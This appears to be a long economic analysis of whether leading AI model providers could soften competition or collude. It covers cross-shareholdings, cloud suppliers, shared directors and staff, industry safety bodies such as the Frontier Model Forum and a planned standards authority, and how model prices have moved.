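Google is also indirectly tied to xAI through its stake in Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. In July 2026 Google said it held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock, according to a brief that ran alongside The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Since SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, the value of this stake depends much less on the market for models.

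### What a stake in a rival does

Suppose Gemini wins a customer from Claude, and $100 of profit moves from Anthropic to Google. Google loses $13.70 as a shareholder in Anthropic, so it is $86.30 better off overall. A stake of this size gives Google little reason to stop competing for individual customers.

A general price cut is different, because it can cost rivals much more than it earns the company making it. If a cut would bring Gemini $10 million and cost Anthropic $100 million, Google would lose $3.7 million overall after counting its share of Anthropic's loss. Google would do better to leave its price alone, and it can do that without any votes at Anthropic.

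Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic, but its exposure is larger because it also holds loans that it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan. Anthropic sold shares at $83, according to SmartAsset, so the value of the loans moves almost as much as the value of shares. If Amazon exchanged all the loans, it would own 23.8 percent of Anthropic, though an ownership cap prevents this for now. A price war that cost Anthropic and OpenAI $100 each could therefore cost Amazon between $16 and $30.

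*Partial Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) examines when stakes like these help rivals collude. Like the basic model, its model assumes identical firms and a price war that leaves them no profit. Under these assumptions, a stake in a rival never makes collusion harder, but it often makes no difference. Collusion lasts only if the firm most tempted to cheat cooperates, and a firm with no stake in any rival is as tempted as before.

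If Google and Anthropic split a market equally, Google's stake in Anthropic would lower the discount factor (δ) Google needs to keep colluding from 0.5 to 0.43. Anthropic owns no part of Google and would still need 0.5, so the stake alone would not help them collude. If Anthropic instead got 53.7 percent of sales, both would need a δ of 0.46.

The result changes if a price war leaves the firms some profit. In the earlier market, buyers want 100 − 10P units and each unit costs $2 to supply. Suppose Google and Anthropic each choose how much to supply, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. If they collude, each supplies 20 units at $6 and earns $80 per period. Anthropic could earn $90 once by cheating, after which both would go back to ordinary competition.

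| | No stake | Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price under ordinary competition | $4.67 | $4.79 |
| Anthropic's profit under ordinary competition | $71 | $78 |
| Lowest δ at which Google colludes | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Lowest δ at which Anthropic colludes | 0.53 | 0.84 |

The stake makes Google less inclined to cheat, but it also makes Google compete less aggressively, because extra output from Gemini would lower the value of its Anthropic shares. Anthropic would therefore lose little from a return to competition, which would leave it with $78 instead of $80. In this example, the stake makes collusion harder to sustain, but customers still pay slightly more because of the stake, even though nobody colludes.

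Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers the sums in the table for computing power "regardless of actual usage", so Google would receive its $111 billion even if Gemini took many of Claude's customers, provided Anthropic could still pay. Using capacity it must pay for anyway costs Anthropic very little extra, so it has a reason to cut prices rather than leave chips idle.

Payments that depend on sales push prices up. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, up to a cap, though Infobae notes that neither company has confirmed the percentage. If a unit costs OpenAI $2 to supply and Microsoft takes a fifth of the price, OpenAI must charge $2.50 to break even. Until OpenAI reaches the cap, the payment has the same effect on its pricing as a 25 percent increase in running costs.

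### The dispute over common ownership

Economists have long argued about whether competition weakens when the same investment funds own shares in several competitors. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tracked US airline fares by route and found that fares rose when the airlines on a route came to have more shareholders in common. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route.

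Funds might buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, which would produce the same correlation. Azar and colleagues therefore studied the 2009 merger of two fund managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with air travel. They found a similar effect.

Much of the criticism concerns how they measured common ownership. Their index extends the HHI by assuming that managers care about a rival's profit to the extent that their own shareholders do. The index therefore depends on market shares as well as ownership, and market shares can change for the same reasons as fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and attributed the correlation to market shares.

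The index can also produce strange results. If a fund owned 5 percent of each of two airlines and very many small savers owned the rest, the formula would imply that each airline gives its rival's profit the same weight as its own. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested such assumptions on breakfast cereal and found that ordinary profit maximisation explained prices better than common ownership did.

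Another dispute is over how a fund with a small stake could soften competition at all. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) found that top managers' pay depended less on their firm's performance when the firm's shareholders also owned more of its competitors. Managers with weaker incentives might compete less hard even if the fund never told them to.

This research is a poor guide to Amazon's and Google's stakes. Funds typically own small voting stakes in most of an industry's firms. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but no votes, and a single share entrusted to Anthropic's founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, according to thezvi. In the airline formula, an investor without votes has no influence on the company's decisions. But Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic in ways a fund cannot, because they supply its computing power and resell its models.

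The debate about common ownership of airlines will become more relevant as AI providers list their shares, since index funds that already own Alphabet and Microsoft will probably buy Anthropic too. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some private funds, including Sequoia, Coatue and Dragoneer, have already invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2025 that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor.

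### Suppliers that serve several rivals

Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, according to Clubic. In 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The company warned investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they sell its products.

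Amazon rents data centre capacity to both of the leading providers. It also offers their models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on its Bedrock service (Amazon, 2026). Amazon can therefore probably see roughly how much each provider sells on Bedrock and how much capacity each has ordered.

A rival would find the capacity orders especially useful. Suppose a provider in the earlier market knows that its only rival will have capacity for either 20 or 50 units next year and will sell all of it. If the provider thinks the two equally likely, its best price is $4.25. If a supplier told it that the rival had ordered capacity for 20, it would charge $5, and if the supplier said 50, it would charge $3.50. A leak can therefore raise or lower the price, so it does not always hurt customers. The greater danger is that rivals could use the orders to check that none of them was expanding.

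A supplier could also arrange the collusion, much as the cinema chain did in *Interstate Circuit*, by asking each provider to hold back its orders on the understanding that the others would too.

Suppliers don't necessarily gain from collusion among their customers. Nvidia, for example, probably earns more when model providers compete to expand. If the providers colluded to raise prices, their own customers would use fewer tokens and the providers would need fewer chips. Nvidia had shares in private companies worth $65.5 billion and data-centre sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). At that rate of sales, a 10 percent fall would cost it about $43 billion a year in revenue.

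A supplier that also makes models can deny its rivals computing power, as Korinek and Vipra warn. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic rents computing power from its rival xAI under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. xAI could use that clause to punish Anthropic for competing too hard, though it would lose the rent. There is no public evidence that any supplier has punished a provider in this way or passed one provider's plans to another.

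### What regulators have found

FTC staff examined three of these relationships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report published in January 2025. The agency ordered Microsoft and OpenAI, and Anthropic and its two main investors, to provide documents. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers and, in some cases, part of their revenue. Some also had the right to be consulted on important decisions, or exclusive rights that limited the developer's dealings with other companies. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services.

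The staff warned that the partnerships could give cloud companies technical and business information that their competitors lacked, make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and make it harder for the partners to change suppliers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They were mainly concerned that a cloud company might use a partnership to shut out rivals, which is a different problem from collusion between OpenAI and Anthropic.

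The partnerships have since become less exclusive. AP's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) reports that Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only cloud provider. Anthropic now uses all three big cloud companies. This makes each developer less dependent on a single supplier, but it also means the same few suppliers now see the business of more rivals.

Regulators have mostly left these investments alone. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic as mergers, and decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. The US Justice Department dropped a proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Court filings from that period showed that Google had no voting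 rights at Anthropic and could not appoint a director or observer to its board.

A case from food delivery shows how a minority stake can lead to a cartel. Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in its competitor Glovo in 2018 and took control of it in 2022. In between, the two agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive business information and divided up national markets. The European Commission fined them €329 million in June 2025. It said owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself, but the stake had made the illegal contacts easier. No regulator has made a similar finding about a model provider and its investors.

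### Directors

A director who serves two competitors learns both companies' plans and has a duty to each. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, therefore forbids the same person from being a director or senior officer of two competing corporations. It applies only to companies with more than roughly $50 million in capital and retained profits, and makes exceptions where they compete for very little business. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that the arrangement raised prices.

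The usual remedy is to resign from one of the boards. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating the overlap. Reid Hoffman was a director of both OpenAI and Microsoft until he left OpenAI's board in 2023.

Board observers cannot vote, but they attend meetings and hear the same confidential discussions as directors. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, and Apple, which had reportedly been about to get one, did not take it. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that companies cannot avoid section 8 of the Clayton Act by using observers instead of directors.

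There is no public evidence that anyone sits on the boards of two of the leading providers today. Section 8 of the Clayton Act restricts such overlaps between competitors, but it would not stop a cloud company from learning through its contracts information similar to what a shared director would learn.

### Staff

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers have moved between the leading companies ever since. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to a start-up, Thinking Machines, about six months later. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

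Researchers who move between companies take know-how with them, even if they take no documents. This helps trailing companies catch up and makes a leader's position less secure, which makes collusion harder. It can also make the companies' models more alike. Former colleagues at rival companies find it easier to talk, and employees of several companies have signed an open letter on the pace of AI development. Friendships make an agreement easier to reach but are not evidence that one exists.

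Employees can change jobs easily in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because courts there won't enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a rival. British law restricts these clauses less. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some employees in Britain, who stayed on its payroll during that time. The FTC tried to ban most non-compete clauses across the United States, but a court blocked the rule in 2024 and the agency abandoned its appeal in September 2025.

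Employers can still sue over trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain confidential information. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026, finding too little to suggest that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong.

Large companies have also hired the leaders of start-ups without buying the companies. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection, a chatbot developer, about $650 million to license its technology and hired most of its staff. In July 2025 Google made a $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hired its chief executive just after OpenAI's plan to buy the company fell through. Such deals can remove a possible maverick without a formal takeover. British regulators still reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger, and cleared it.

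Employers who agree not to recruit each other's staff weaken competition for workers. In September 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of making such agreements in pairs, mostly by promising not to cold-call each other's employees. It brought a similar case against Lucasfilm that December. Pixar and Lucasfilm had also agreed to tell each other about job offers and not to raise an offer if the other company made a counteroffer. The companies settled by accepting a five-year ban on such agreements, without paying a fine.

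About 64,000 workers then brought a class action. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The judge rejected the other four companies' offer of $324.5 million as too low, then approved a $415 million settlement in 2015. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) estimated that the agreements lowered salaries at the companies involved by 5.6 percent.

According to the court records, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin reported that Steve Jobs of Apple had threatened "war" in 2005 if Google hired from one Apple team. Facebook acted as a maverick, refusing in 2008 to limit its recruiting from Google and continuing to hire Google's staff.

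No public complaint accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of agreeing not to recruit from one another, and some companies have competed hard for staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. But two companies could still have a no-poach agreement while a third recruits aggressively. The earlier no-poach agreements lasted for years while Facebook was recruiting from Google.

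## What do the providers' joint bodies do, and what do members learn from each other?

Model providers meet openly in bodies they have set up to deal with the dangers of AI, whereas the Silicon Valley no-poach agreements were private deals between pairs of companies. The oldest of these bodies, the Frontier Model Forum, dates from 2023. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body to set safety standards, and six companies signed an accord at the White House on safety controls.

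An industry association can serve the same purposes as the organisations that successful cartels set up, such as agreeing on terms and keeping newcomers out. But rivals can also meet in an association for years without doing any of this, and the risk of collusion depends mostly on what they tell each other.

### Which information is dangerous

In the earlier example, two firms cannot see each other's sales and must fight a two-period price war whenever one of them sells nothing (δ is 0.9, and there is no demand in one period out of five). If an association publishes accurate total sales after every period, the firms can tell a collapse in demand from a secret price cut, so they no longer fight by mistake. The value of colluding then rises by about a third, from 3.0 to 4.0 times what the whole market earns in a normal period.

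Even industry totals can help firms collude when an industry has very few firms. With two firms, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find its rival's. With three or more, firms can still use the total to detect that someone has broken the agreement, but not to identify who. Figures for each firm are more dangerous because they let the others punish the one that cheated.

Old figures are less useful for collusion than recent ones. Three firms with a monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.95 could collude if they learned of a price cut a month after it happened, but not if they learned of it a year later, because 0.95¹² is only 0.54 and they need 0.67.

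Courts have made similar distinctions. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the US Supreme Court held that a scheme among 365 hardwood producers was illegal, although it contained no explicit agreement on prices or output. The producers, who accounted for about a third of national output, sent their association copies of their orders, their price lists, and regular figures for stock and production. The association circulated the details to all of them, and its statistics manager warned them against producing too much.

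Eight tractor manufacturers with almost 90 percent of the British market shared vehicle registration data that showed how many tractors each rival had recently sold in each dealer's territory. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992, even though the manufacturers shared no prices, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998. In such a concentrated market, the data would have quickly exposed any firm that tried to win customers from the others. The Commission did not object to the exchange of individual manufacturers' figures that were more than a year old.

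For model providers, the equivalent of the tractor data would be recent figures on discounts, chip orders or sales to large customers. Planned release dates would also be sensitive. A description of a new kind of cyberattack is usually much less sensitive, because rivals learn little from it about how hard the provider sharing it intends to compete.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore meet there with the cloud companies that supply and partly own them. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board. The Forum develops safety practices, supports research and helps members share information, but does not lobby.

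The Forum defines a frontier model fairly broadly, as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so their developers could probably meet this test.

The other entry criteria leave more room for judgement. According to a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company had to publish its guidelines for assessing risks, support outside evaluations, fund the Forum for at least three years, and show that its own safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. The last requirement does not give the Forum itself any power to delay a release.

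In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards), information about attackers, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The list does not include prices, customers or computing capacity.

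Members argue that they cannot produce this knowledge alone. Suppose each of four providers independently finds 40 percent of the jailbreaks that work on all their models. Each misses 60 percent, but if they pool their findings, they miss only 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. The gain is smaller if they search in the same places. But attackers reuse methods, and a provider that learns of one early can fix its model before anyone tries it there.

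If members share only with each other, outsiders are left with the original 60 percent. Attackers can then turn to the outsiders' models, and members gain a safety advantage that has little to do with their own efforts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum planned to address this with a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. By then members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. By the Forum's own assessment, its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. The update gives no figures for how much members shared or what they fixed as a result.

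Dangerous capabilities are the most commercially sensitive of the three categories. If Anthropic warned the others that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, it would also reveal how far its research had got. It is not public whether members share findings about unreleased models. In an issue brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might voluntarily tell a government agency about a new capability or early results from internal testing. Telling an agency carries less risk to competition than telling rivals, provided the agency doesn't pass the details on to them.

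The Forum also publishes information on risks and safety practices on its website, which its director, Meserole (2026), distinguished in testimony from the private channel. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that the Forum published in November. A jailbreak gets up to three points each for how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Security teams at different companies could use the scale to decide what to fix first. The Forum warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a company can ignore the flaw, and it invited comments on the draft until 21 December.

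### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

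Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The three companies originally wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

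Their working group discussed several possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

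The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work. The companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

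By early December no one had publicly confirmed that the authority had opened, and its membership rules, powers and fees were unknown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were still calling for shared safety standards in a post on 1 December, which suggests that the authority had not yet set any.

The comparison with FINRA omits an important difference between FINRA and an authority without government oversight. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

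The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, suggests why a supervisor is needed. Prices on the Nasdaq stock market once moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading shares almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which investors paid, at 25 cents a share or more, when it could have been 12.5. The SEC found that dealers had pressured others who broke the convention, and in 1996 it censured the association for failing to police the market.

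### What pre-release testing would reveal

An organisation that tests models before release also learns roughly when companies plan to release them. Suppose a provider could spend another month fixing faults, which would be worth $30 million to it, but it would lose $100 million in sales if a rival released a model during that month. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance of this, so waiting would lose it $40 million in sales on average. That is $10 million more than the fixes are worth, so it releases at once. If it learned from the tester that the rival wasn't ready, it would wait.

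Two providers that know each other's timetables could both slow down without agreeing to do so. Customers would wait longer for models but get better-tested ones. The providers could also use this knowledge to delay improvements that were already safe. A tester can prevent both kinds of delay by keeping each company's timetable from the others, but the safety benefit of the extra month would then be lost.

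Elon Musk has proposed that rivals test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so rivals can do such work. But if they did it before every release, each company would know what the others were about to sell.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. Tam, in *United States*, places it among the administration's voluntary measures and notes that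 several bipartisan bills in Congress, none of which had become law, would make audits and incident reports compulsory.

The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the earlier plan, but it committed them to much less and does not require the companies to exchange data. However, thezvi, in *AI #188*, read it as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. If several companies hired the same auditor, it would learn about their unreleased models and could pass information from one company to another, as a shared adviser can in a price cartel.

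A voluntary safety standard is hard to sustain for much the same reason as a cartel. A company that quietly skips a costly test saves money and releases sooner, while its rivals keep their promises. Those rivals can respond only if they find out, so an effective standard needs some of the monitoring that would also help a cartel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this weakness in his December post, arguing that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

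A second voluntary declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, followed in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, signed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed.

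| Body | What members would learn | Who can join | Power to delay a rival's release | Outsiders with a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Developers that meet its criteria and help fund it | None published | None on the board, which consists of members' representatives |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided, possibly incident reports and test results | Undecided | Undecided | Outside candidates for senior posts, but no government oversight |
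| White House accord | No exchange required | Six companies signed | None | An independent auditor for each company |
| Paris call | Early warnings and disclosed risks | Open to new signatories | None, though signatories promise to shut down their own systems if they malfunction | Six governments |

### Who writes the standards

In September, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding what they would be. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors.

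Rules can protect established companies even when they apply equally to everyone. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a provider that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The rules might still be worthwhile if the smaller company's model is just as dangerous, so the cost alone doesn't show that anyone wrote them in bad faith.

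Waiting times could matter more than money. The best model on Epoch's index changed about once every seven weeks. A six-week wait for a certificate would not change the order of releases if it applied to every company. But Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators have permanent access to the leading developers. If those developers had evaluators on site while a newcomer had to queue for one, the newcomer could lose most of its time at the top. The planned authority could cause this without a formal veto if large customers or governments insisted on its certificate.

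*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was a US Supreme Court case about makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring who wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential model safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had a safety argument as well as a commercial motive, since they argued that plastic pipes could give off toxic fumes in a fire. The Court let the verdict against the largest of them stand, because people with an economic interest in restraining competition had exercised the association's decision-making authority.

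Developers of open-weight models could end up in the same position as the plastic-pipe makers. According to 李, the planned authority would decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Companies with closed models would then have written the first rules, which might include requirements that open-weight developers cannot meet, such as being able to withdraw a model after release.

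The members can reply that they know their own systems best and that waiting for every developer to agree could take years. Two months after Gomez made his accusation, his company, Cohere, signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the two sides don't disagree much about common standards themselves.

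## Do prices look competitive, and what would coordinated pricing cost customers?

Model prices have fallen steeply on most measures, and Epoch AI sees falling API prices as a sign of a more competitive market. But costs have fallen too, and colluding firms also tend to charge less when their costs fall. How much prices have fallen also depends heavily on how one measures them.

### How fast have prices fallen?

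One way to measure how fast prices are falling is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Epoch AI found that matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents by December 2024. It estimated the trend as a 40-fold fall per year, with estimates for other tests and scores ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall per year for a given level of performance. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall per year, based on the cost of completing tasks.

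These estimates follow the cheapest seller, but many customers buy from others. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected list prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026 and used test scores to measure quality. Zhu estimated that the price of a model of constant ability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. The price of any one model fell by only 7 percent a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Customers gained mainly because new models were better than the old ones and cost about as much.

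Two other estimates are close to Zhu's. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| What the estimate follows | Period | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed test score | 2021 to early 2025 | 89% to 99.9% | Epoch AI |
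| Cost of a given test performance | Up to 2025 | 80% to 90% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of completing a task | 2023 to 2026 | 92% | Epoch AI |
| Quality-adjusted prices | January 2024 to April 2026 | About 51% | OECD |
| Token prices, economy and mid-tier models | 2020 to 2026 | 47% and 36% | Du |
| Quality-adjusted list prices | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | Zhu |
| List price of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | Zhu |

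The rate of decline depends heavily on the period measured. Zhu's index fell only in 2025, and half of that fall came in the two months when DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered his data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

The price trend also depends on whether one counts tokens or finished tasks. If the price per token falls by 40 percent but a task takes twice as many tokens, the task costs 20 percent more. The OECD warns that agents may raise the cost of using AI in this way, and Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often take more steps. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price per task. That result doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, because he had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month.

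Average prices paid have fallen quickly too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink* cites data from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, showing a 35 percent fall between the end of June and 20 October 2026, to 59 cents per million tokens. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports a further 39 percent fall in one month. But an average also falls when customers move to cheaper models. If half of all tokens cost $4 per million and half cost 10 cents, the average is $2.05. If the expensive share then shrinks to a quarter, the average drops to about $1.08, even though no seller has changed its prices.

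### The price of the best model

A customer who always wants the best model has had a different experience. The table shows the price per million tokens of each company's main top model, using Zhu's mix of three input tokens to one output token.

| Date | OpenAI | Price | Anthropic | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | Claude 3 Opus | $30 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $3.44 | Claude Opus 4.1 | $30 |
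| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.25 | Claude Fable 5 | $20 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $20 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $20 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $16 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $16 |

OpenAI's price rose almost sixfold in about a year, until it matched Anthropic's. That looks suspicious on its own, but GPT-6 Astra is probably a much larger model than GPT-5 and so costs more to run. Woolf thinks Astra is about the size of Fable 5.1. Gundlach and colleagues also found that reaching the frontier takes more and more spending even as older abilities become cheap. The comparison also depends on which models are included. The table leaves out OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4.5, which cost $75 for input and $150 for output in early 2025.

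Some prices rose in late 2026, or were about to. According to TecAdmin, the prices of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon would double when their introductory discount ended on 1 December, bringing them level with Claude Opus 5.5. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of price changes, lists another doubling on 1 January 2027 for two of Google's cheaper Flash models. Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates* (2026) reports that Alibaba more than tripled its output price for a DeepSeek model in October, though this rests on one price tracker that gave no explanation.

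Announcing a price rise in advance helps customers plan, but it also lets rivals respond before the rise takes effect. In 1992 the US Justice Department accused eight airlines of negotiating fares this way, by posting future increases in a shared database and then withdrawing or changing them depending on what the others did. Google's announcements look different, because TecAdmin and oaoage record one date and one new price for each model, with no withdrawals or revisions.

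### Why neither falling prices nor high margins settle the question

In the earlier market, where buyers want 100 − 10P units and each unit costs $2 to supply, the competitive price is $2 and the fully collusive price is $6. If the running cost halves to $1, the competitive price also halves, but the collusive price falls only to $5.50. Colluding firms pass on half of the saving here, but that share depends on the demand curve. If every 1 percent rise in price instead cut sales by 2 percent, colluding firms would do best by charging twice their running cost, so their price would also halve when the cost did. Someone who saw only that 50 percent fall could wrongly conclude that the firms were competing.

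It would therefore be useful to compare prices with costs. Suppose a model's price falls from $10 to $6 in a year while its running cost falls from $4 to $2. The price has dropped by 40 percent, but the provider's gross margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) has risen from 60 to 67 percent.

Margins are also hard to interpret because of training costs. As before, the firms in the example must charge $4 to break even if training costs 120 per period. Differences between models or a shortage of capacity could keep the price at $4 without collusion, and the firms' gross margin would then be 50 percent. Colluding at $6 would raise it to 67 percent, which is not a dramatic difference in a company's accounts. If training costs rose to 160, the firms would need the full $6 to break even. At 180 they would lose money even while colluding perfectly, so a loss doesn't prove that firms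 are competing.

Training costs also change the estimate of harm. Compared with the break-even price of $4, collusion at $6 costs buyers 100 per period. The firms gain 40 of this, and the other 60 is deadweight loss. Comparing $6 with $2 instead raises the estimate to 240, but no provider could survive at a price of $2.

### What the providers' accounts show

The Information reported that in October 2025 OpenAI kept about 70 percent of its revenue after the cost of running its models for paying users, up from about 35 percent in January 2024. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers in the market, also had list prices far above its running costs. In March 2025 it published a calculation for one day's traffic. At full list prices it would have earned about $562,000, against about $87,000 in chip costs, a margin of 85 percent. Its actual revenue was much lower, partly because a lot of the use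 was free.

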